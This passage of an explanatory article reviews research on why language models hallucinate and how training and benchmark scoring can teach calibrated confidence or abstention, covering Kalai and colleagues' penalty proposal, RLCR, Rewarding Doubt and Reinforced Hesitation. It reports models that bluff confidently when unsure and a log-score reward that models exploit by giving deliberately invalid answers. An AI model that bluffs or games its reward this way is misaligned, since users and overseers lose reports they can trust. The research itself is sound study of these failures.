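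The same researchers tried two ways of getting a model to assess itself. In the first, the model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. When they kept only the answers that scored above 50%, accuracy rose on tasks ranging from trivia to programming. In the second, they trained an extra component to estimate, before any answer, how likely the model was to get the question right. The estimate rose when they added a relevant source document or a useful hint. This ability carried over in part from trivia to mathematics and code, but the estimates were poorly calibrated on those new tasks. Replacing one multiple-choice option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, which is a bad sign for abstention because declining to choose is a similar task.

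So DeepSeek-V3 may well have had some internal indication that it didn't know Kalai's birthday. The second half of the paper is about why it answered anyway.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and the model's best guess has probability p of being right. Guessing has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

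The proof holds even for a birthday, where p, the chance of guessing correctly, is 1/365. It also holds for a model with retrieval, because when a search finds nothing, a guess still scores higher on average than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues conclude that an honest model will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure.

In the summary OpenAI published with the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

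To find out how common this kind of grading is, they examined ten influential benchmarks, most of them from two popular leaderboards.

| Benchmarks | Main score | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | Right or wrong, mostly multiple choice | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam | Right or wrong against a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Whether the reply follows each instruction | None |
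| SWE-bench | Whether a software fix passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench, which uses real conversations, may score a bluff higher than an admission of ignorance. Its scoring guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which would include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error separately, and it was above 70% for most models at the time. But calibration error doesn't measure how often a model is wrong, since a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect calibration score.

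The survey is small, with benchmarks chosen for their influence. One of the two leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection that includes some tests where "I don't know" is the right answer. The survey also doesn't show that benchmark scores cause models to guess, and according to the summary, evaluations don't do so directly. The argument is that developers want to top the leaderboards and build models accordingly. That is plausible, particularly since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often grades answers during training in the same right-or-wrong way, but the paper contains no experiment testing how a change in scoring affects models.

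### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test should state a confidence threshold, t, in its instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

The threshold t sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is zero when p equals t, positive when p is higher and negative when it is lower. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence is above the stated threshold and abstain when it is below.

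| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

(The first version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) A model that is 80% confident should answer at the first two thresholds but not at the third. The threshold also puts a number on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which OpenAI's ranking of outcomes in its *Model Spec* does not do.

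The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have also done so. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold openly. If a test keeps its penalty secret, cautious and bold answering can both be reasonable, and which model scores higher depends on a number that neither was given. If the question states the threshold, a single model can be the best at every threshold. They also propose putting the penalties in benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

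"Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls the desired result *behavioral calibration*, which means that at any stated threshold, the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and declines otherwise. An evaluator can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The model never has to state a percentage, which avoids replies like "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

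Penalizing wrong answers changes which of the two OpenAI models scores higher. Per 100 SimpleQA questions, o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini 24 to 22 with no penalty, but a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer gives o4-mini 24 − 75 = −51 points and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 − 26 = −4. A program that always said "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0. This rescoring is slightly unfair to the models, since they weren't told about a penalty and might have declined more questions if they had been.

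Models can respond to such instructions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice and gave them to four models, including GPT-4o and a model from the DeepSeek-V3 family. They first measured each model's confidence without an option to abstain, then repeated the questions with one. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of the other explanations they tested, such as the question's topic. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activity directly. Raising the confidence signal made the model abstain less and lowering it had the opposite effect, so confidence was a cause of the behavior. Finally, they varied the confidence thresholds stated in the instructions, and the models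 used their confidence to apply those thresholds.

This is encouraging for the proposal, but the conditions favored abstaining. The second-round instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and abstaining only required choosing option 5. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, still abstained on just 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. A model that applies a threshold correctly can also be overconfident. If it is 90% confident in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, it will answer at t = 0.75 and lose points on average.

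### Limits and objections

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude because they leave out hedged answers, omitted details and clarifying questions. An essay or a biography can contain one false sentence or twenty, and either counts as a single error in their theory. The theory also can't handle questions whose meaning depends on something the user left unsaid, such as a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does in real use, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm varies with the application and the user. A deployer can estimate that harm more easily. An airline, for example, knows roughly how much a wrong refund promise and a call to an agent each cost, and could use those figures to set its own threshold.

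*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a review of the paper in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, accepts the argument about incentives but doubts that new scoring will be enough. Its main concern is questions that differ from the training data. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's son, saying "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the riddle is changed so that the mother dies, the surgeon is simply the father, but models have still answered that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. They gave the answer that fits the familiar version. A rule about declining when unsure doesn't prevent such errors if the model is confident in its answer.

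The paper does list unfamiliar questions among the causes of error, but its remedy depends on the model having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The evidence from Kadavath and colleagues supports the newsletter here, since their trained predictor was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. Penalties could still help somewhat. Training with them would punish confident errors as well as hesitant ones, which should reduce overconfidence on the kinds of question the training covers. But a customer with an unusual problem may well ask a kind of question that the training doesn't cover.

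The Algorithmic Bridge also asks why AI companies would adopt a scoring system that exposes their products' flaws. Kalai and colleagues would answer that once the main leaderboards change, every company faces the same rules and caution no longer lowers anyone's rank. But somebody has to move first, and until then a company that trains its model to abstain will score lower than competitors that don't.

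A reader's comment below the review objects more bluntly that the paper blames the tests for a fault in the technology. That is unfair to the first half of the paper, which traces the errors to pretraining, but the objection is stronger against the second half. The abstract states that the problem "can only be addressed" by changing how existing benchmarks score answers. Yet OpenAI's own figures show a model with about a third of its predecessor's errors and only two points less accuracy, at a time when the benchmarks still rewarded guessing. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, but developers can evidently reduce false answers before the benchmarks change.

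As of early December 2026, none of the ten benchmarks in the survey appears to have added a deduction for errors to its main score. A newer benchmark called AA-Omniscience does deduct points for wrong answers, and a training method called Reinforced Hesitation uses error penalties in its reward. Kalai and colleagues warned that a separate hallucination test would not be enough, although it does give deployers a published error rate to consider when they choose a model.

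## RLCR: training a model to state a numerical confidence

Kalai and colleagues want tests to penalize wrong answers. Developers can also build a penalty into training by changing the reward. One method is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues developed at MIT and presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The model states a probability with every answer, and the reward depends on both the answer and the probability.

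### From answer to update

The model writes its response in four labeled parts: its reasoning, a final answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the longer version of the instructions, the model is told to raise specific doubts in the analysis, such as an ambiguity in the question, and not to suggest corrections there. A separate format reward encourages the model to include all four parts in the right order.

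A checker then compares the final answer with a reference answer. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

reward = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

To update the model, Damani and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason. The model writes several responses to the same question (32 in these experiments), and GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average. It then makes the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely. Here is the comparison for a group of four:

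| Response | RLVR reward | Relative to average | RLCR reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 1 | +0.50 | 0.99 | +0.78 |
| Right, 50% confident | 1 | +0.50 | 0.75 | +0.54 |
| Wrong, 30% confident | 0 | −0.50 | −0.09 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | 0 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −1.02 |

RLVR discourages the two wrong responses equally. RLCR discourages the confident one more than three times as strongly as the doubtful one.

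### Why the best number is the true probability

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward for stating a confidence of q is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². With p = 0.6, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.36 − 0.4² = 0.20. The checker only marks answers right or wrong, without access to p, but over many similar questions stating p still earns the highest average reward.

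The formula also favors accuracy, because p² rises with p. If a model is choosing between a date with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance, the expected reward is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would be perfectly calibrated, but its reward would be 0.

This incentive is weaker at low confidence, however, which could matter for hard problems. For a given q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so the difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. Under RLVR, it is always 1.

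### A calibration score that rewards giving up

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected reward for an honest model is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which at p = 0.5 comes to 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is sure to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, earns 0 + ln 1 = 0. A model with an even chance of being right therefore earns more by giving up. The break-even point is a chance of about 65%, according to Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

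Damani and colleagues derive a general condition that, at any stated confidence q, the calibration penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than 1, the reward for being right. With the Brier score, the excess is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never above 1. With the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which is 4.6 at 1% confidence and grows without limit as q approaches 0.

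They tested this on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the log score, it almost always gave the invalid answer, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier score, it got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. However, when they trained a model on real questions with the log score, it did not fall into giving invalid answers.

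Tan and colleagues later found the same collapse on real questions, using a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. On DeepMath, a set of math problems, RLVR reached between 39% and 53% accuracy depending on difficulty, while the log reward brought accuracy close to zero. On reading questions with some of the evidence removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 20% on the easy ones and from 21% to 2% on the hard ones. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the weight of the Brier score also makes giving up earn more reward than trying when the chance of being right is below 50%. This change ruined accuracy on DeepMath as well, but the original RLCR reward did not.

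"Unknown" can be the right reply to a customer, but here the point at which the model replies this way is a side effect of the formula. Nobody chose that point based on the consequences of an error.

### The HotpotQA experiment

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two different paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs per question, keeping both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

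They compared RLCR with the untrained base model and with several ways of getting a confidence from an RLVR model. The simplest was to ask the model for a number after it had answered. They also trained a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right, and a probe, a much simpler predictor based on the first model's internal activity. Another method averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The tests used 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present and six datasets not used in training.

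| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, asked for a number | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR with probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
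| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR and RLCR differ in HotpotQA accuracy by well under the margin of error, which is about three points. The classifier is competitive on familiar questions, but it requires running two large models and separates right answers from wrong ones less well on the other datasets.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the RLVR model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A company that can't retrain a model should therefore expect little improvement from prompting it to analyze its uncertainty.

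One test question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLVR model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", described him in its analysis as not well known in the field, and gave 25% confidence. RLCR trains a model to attach a low number to a guess, but not to withhold it. In a customer service chat, the deployer would still have to act on the number, for example by handing the question to a human, or have the model express its doubt in words.

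The results carried over to other models, though not equally well. With OLMo-2, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 under RLVR to 0.09 under RLCR, but with the newer Qwen3-8B it fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Mathematics and a costly warm-up

Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 math problems. RLCR cut ECE on three math datasets from 0.26 to 0.10, with 72.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for RLVR. The classifier had the same ECE as RLCR and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On unfamiliar, mostly non-mathematical questions, RLCR's ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for RLVR.

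The model's analyses of its math answers were vague, so the researchers added a warm-up before the reinforcement learning, in which the model imitated 500 analyses by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration of all on math, an ECE of 0.08, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% without the warm-up to 43.8% with it.

The researchers read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, which made the drop in accuracy look like forgetting. When they added an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there for non-math questions, accuracy recovered to 49.8%. The confidence scores alone would not have revealed this fault, and a company that trains a model on a narrow set of questions could easily cause a similar one.

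### Does ordinary reinforcement learning make models overconfident?

In the MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, co-lead author Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The evidence mostly supports her. On the six unfamiliar datasets, RLVR raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. But on HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became much more accurate, so its high confidence was wrong less often.

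Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed Qwen3-8B through RLVR training on math. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. To keep rising accuracy from hiding overconfidence, they counted only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy. Overconfidence measured from token probabilities grew from 0.312 to 0.362, but overconfidence in the model's stated numbers fell from 0.426 to 0.363 on average across five math benchmarks. The stated numbers also became less informative, with AUROC falling from 0.61 to 0.53. In the MIT experiment, the RLVR model stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for nearly all its HotpotQA answers, and its AUROC was 0.50. The more consistent harm across the two experiments is therefore that stated confidence no longer helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

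RLVR's reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so training doesn't correct inaccurate confidence. Ma and colleagues also prove that, unless the developer adds a term that preserves variety, the model earns the highest reward by putting all its probability on correct responses, and that an optimal model can put it all on a single one. Training thus pushes the model toward certainty, which can persist on new questions that the model answers incorrectly.

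### Training only the confidence

A developer can use the log score safely by preventing the model from changing its answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; also presented at ICLR in 2026) has the model answer first, treats that answer as fixed, then asks for a confidence from 0 to 10 and trains only the tokens that express it. The reward is the log score, with no term for correctness. Because the model can't swap a doubtful answer for one that is sure to be wrong, it can't change p, the probability that its answer is correct, and it earns the highest expected reward by stating p.

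When Damani and colleagues rewarded the whole response for calibration alone, using a Brier-only reward without this separation, accuracy fell to zero.

The log score penalizes a wrong answer given with complete certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Bani-Harouni and colleagues limit the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, since ln 0 is undefined. Before rescaling, the log penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at a confidence of 9 out of 10 and 6.9 at 10 out of 10. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.81 and 1.

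Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lowered its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model's ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 even though it had no medical training. However, its AUROC there was 0.66, which means that its confidence still separates right medical answers from wrong ones poorly. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, AUROC improved but ECE did not (0.29, against 0.28 before training).

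Freezing the answers prevents this training from lowering accuracy, but also from raising it. Damani and colleagues built a similar variant that kept an RLVR model's answers out of the training and used the Brier score to reward only its analysis and confidence. It was less well calibrated than RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.03. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other.

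Both methods learn from single outcomes, which are noisy. If a model has a 60% chance on some question, the checker returns 1 or 0 each time and never 0.6. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace the outcome with a smoother target, which they build in three steps:

1. The model answers each training question several times, and software measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The measure is an entropy, −Σ λ log λ, where the λs are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the answers. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two unrelated meanings, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.
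2. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to examples marked right or wrong, converts the entropy into a probability of error.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability. As in *Rewarding Doubt*, the answer is already fixed.

After training, the model needs only one pass to state its uncertainty, whereas measuring agreement directly would require sampling several answers to every customer question. On trivia and search questions, the method reached an ECE of 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a Brier-only reward. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems not used in training, it reached 3.15%, compared with 33.28%. AUROC was about the same for both methods, so the gain is only in calibration. The comparison doesn't test full RLCR, which also rewards correct answers.

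Jenane and colleagues tested a single 7-billion-parameter model. Their target also misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common 30-day refund rule and repeats it for a shop that allows only 14 days, all its sampled answers will agree, and the target will indicate low uncertainty.

### Hard problems and coarse numbers

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy on harder problems, although the MIT article describes it as a fix "without giving up any accuracy". On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition, accuracy was 40.0% with RLVR and 32.8% with RLCR. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this gap amounts to about two problems. On one set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% with RLVR to 26.7% with RLCR. On an easier math set it rose from 88.0% to 90.2%, and the average over five math benchmarks hardly changed, from 57.4%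 to 56.5%.

They explain the loss as a conflict between accuracy and calibration. An overconfident model's correct responses tend to be more confident than its incorrect ones, so making correct responses more likely also raises average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it. Their method, DCPO, applies one reward to the reasoning and answer and another to the confidence. It scored 41.6% on the same AIME problems, with a lower calibration error than RLCR.

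The incentive to be right shrinks at low confidence, which may also contribute. Tan and colleagues tested seven rewards under which a model never gains by giving up. The one with the smallest bonus for being right at low confidence led to by far the lowest accuracy on DeepMath. Its accuracy on the easiest problems was 33%, compared with 53% for RLVR.

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result from applying RLCR to a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. ECE was 0.065 on the easier math set but 0.321 on the 2025 AIME and 0.517 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy on GPQA was 17.3%, against 36.0% with RLVR. Random guessing among four options would get 25%, so a formatting fault like the one after the MIT warm-up may partly explain the low score. Wang, Zuo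 and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune RLCR carefully.

Stated numbers also tend to be coarse. In tests on programming problems, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained with RLCR or DCPO still used only a few values, and that right and wrong answers shared those values. One cause, which Wang and colleagues point out in their study of confidence priors, is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already produces. If a model almost never states 30%, it gets almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. As a result, a deployer who raises a cut-off from 82% to 88% may see no change, while raising it to 91% may send half the questions to human agents.

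### What the method needs, and where it stops

All these methods require a way to check whether the model's training answers are right. Damani and colleagues kept only math problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker could destabilize training. On HotpotQA, they required an exact match with the reference answer. For a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence, and an exact-match checker would mark that answer wrong. A model trained this way learns to estimate the probability that the checker will accept its answer, which is not quite the probability that the answer is right. To train a support assistant this way, someone would first have to build a large set of customer questions with reliable answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that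 another language model could grade the answers instead, but then the grader's mistakes would affect the confidence too.

On unfamiliar questions, RLCR still has a large calibration error, with confidence sometimes too high and sometimes too low. On SimpleQA, the HotpotQA-trained model got 12% right with an ECE of 0.34, so it was still far too confident. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right with an ECE of 0.30, so it was mostly too doubtful. RLVR had an ECE of only 0.09 there, because a model that is always nearly certain looks calibrated on easy questions. A shop's assistant could therefore hand off too many routine requests and too few unusual ones.

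The models in these experiments had about 2 to 9 billion parameters. No leading developer appears to have disclosed using RLCR for its chatbots. The closest commercial example is TypeSafe's Jev, a model that makes narrow decisions and reports probabilities for them. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), TypeSafe trains Jev with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but hasn't published the details. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Jev was only mildly overconfident when judging whether texts contained hallucinations, while two GPT-6 models had ECEs of 0.157 and 0.187.

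Leading chatbots differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5's most confident answers averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy when the evidence was easy to find, but 93.5% confidence and 88.9% accuracy when it was buried. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested a much harder task, identifying the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with 17.5% average confidence and 27% accuracy, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time. Differences this large suggest that training affects calibration, but they don't show which developers, if any, reward it directly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also found that newer models are not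 always better calibrated.

Overconfidence can depend more on the questions than on the choice of model. Across the decision models in the hallucination-judging test, differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while differences between models accounted for 15%.

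## Reinforced Hesitation: training a model to say "I don't know"

A model trained with RLCR gives an uncertain guess a low confidence score, but the customer still sees the guess. Reinforced Hesitation trains the model to say "I don't know" instead. Mohamadi, Wang and Li proposed the method in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) as a small change to RLVR. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ (lambda) points, a penalty the developer chooses before training.

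### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = (1 + λ)p − λ

Declining gets a reward of 0, so answering has a higher expected reward only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 90% for λ = 9, and about 99% for λ = 100. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis. With λ = 0, the threshold is zero and the method is ordinary RLVR. Kalai and colleagues want to put the same rule in test instructions, while Reinforced Hesitation uses it in training.

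The formula doesn't include a value for p, so the model has to learn from experience which questions it tends to get wrong. It does this through the same comparison within groups of responses that RLCR uses. Suppose the model writes four responses to a hard question, with one right, two wrong and one "I don't know". Under RLVR these earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as the errors. With λ = 1 they earn 1, −1, −1 and 0. The average is −0.25, and "I don't know" is above it, so training makes it more likely. On an easy question where the other three responses are right, the average is 0.75, so training makes "I don't know" less likely.

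### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Retraining a model is expensive, so Mohamadi and colleagues first checked whether an instruction would be enough. They tested 11 leading models of 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on school math (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). In the prompt, they offered "I don't know" as an option, set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and told the model to maximize its expected score.

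The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. None abstained on MedQA, although their error rates there ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, even a 6% error rate loses a model about 6 points per question on average, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten every model. In one response to a math problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, gave that reply, and then gave a wrong number.

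GPQA was the exception, where GPT-4o abstained on 5% of questions with no stated penalty and on 21% with a penalty of 100. A warning can therefore have some effect when the questions are hard enough.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% then changed average abstention by less than one percentage point. A deployer can apparently make such models abstain often just by naming the option, but has very little control over how often.

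### Puzzles, math and medicine

The main training experiment used Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which from what they say about each other. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven characters, about a third of them hard. They trained a separate model for each of six λ values (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20). They prompted each model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident.

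The λ = 0 model almost never declined to answer and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The λ = 1 model got 77.5% right and declined 19.5%, which leaves 3% wrong, though the paper also gives a figure below 2%. Models with λ between 1 and 5 declined about 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones, even though nothing in the input marked a puzzle as easy or hard. The λ = 10 model got under 1% wrong, and the λ = 20 model declined everything.

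Two further experiments used more realistic questions. One trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition math, and the other trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| λ | Threshold | Math: declined | Math: wrong | Math: accuracy of answers given | Medical: declined | Medical: wrong | Medical: accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
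| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 46.2% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 78.9% | 5.2% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 0.9% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% | – | – |

The same λ affects the two models very differently. The math model is usually right, so a threshold of 83% reduces its coverage by 13%. The medical model is right half the time, and at the same threshold it answers only 7 questions in 100. A developer can't choose λ based only on how serious an error would be, because a weak model with a strict threshold is accurate when it answers but rarely answers.

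### Why a model does best at its own penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then tested every model at every penalty. With no penalty, the λ = 0 puzzle model did best, scoring 0.84 points per puzzle. With a penalty of 20 points per error, it scored −2.36 and the λ = 10 model scored 0.56.

The math results show where the difference comes from. In the run used for this comparison, the λ = 10 model gave 25 fewer right answers per 100 problems than the λ = 0 model, and about 8 fewer wrong ones. That exchange lowers the score if the penalty for an error is 1 and raises it if the penalty is 5, with the break-even point at about 3. Each model has learned to give up right answers to avoid wrong ones at roughly the rate its own λ justifies, so it answers too often when the penalty is higher than that and abstains too often when it is lower.

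The match is only approximate, however. On math, the model trained at a given penalty scored highest when tested at that same penalty for penalties of 0, 1 and 10. At 2 and 5, the model trained at the next lower penalty scored slightly higher. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute similar mismatches on the puzzles to randomness and imperfect optimization.

In theory, RLCR with a cut-off at λ/(1 + λ) should make the same decisions as Reinforced Hesitation. To test this, Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR model on the same math problems. At λ = 1, the two methods gave similar results. Raising RLCR's cut-off from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, presumably because the model stated so few different confidence levels. At a 91% cut-off, it declined 55% of the problems, while the Reinforced Hesitation model trained at λ = 10 declined 34% and had almost the same share of wrong answers. Training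 the decision directly therefore kept many more right answers when the penalty for errors was high.

### R-Tuning: labeling what a model does not know

Before researchers used reinforcement learning for this, they taught abstention with examples. The best-known method is *R-Tuning* (2023), which its developers presented at a conference in 2024. It has to establish in advance what the model doesn't know:

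1. The model answers a large set of training questions that have reference answers.
2. Software compares each answer with the reference. A match puts the question in the "sure" group and a mismatch puts it in the "unsure" group.
3. The model trains on the same questions. Each example contains the reference answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In a variant called R-Tuning-R, the model declines the "unsure" questions outright.

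The labels are crude. A lucky guess counts as knowledge, so on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing would have about a quarter of its guesses labelled as knowledge. A question the model would get right 45% of the time and one it would never get right can both be labelled "unsure". The labels also fit only the version of the model that produced them, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, so the developer would have to collect them again after further training. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the model's current responses throughout training.

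### Paying for abstention

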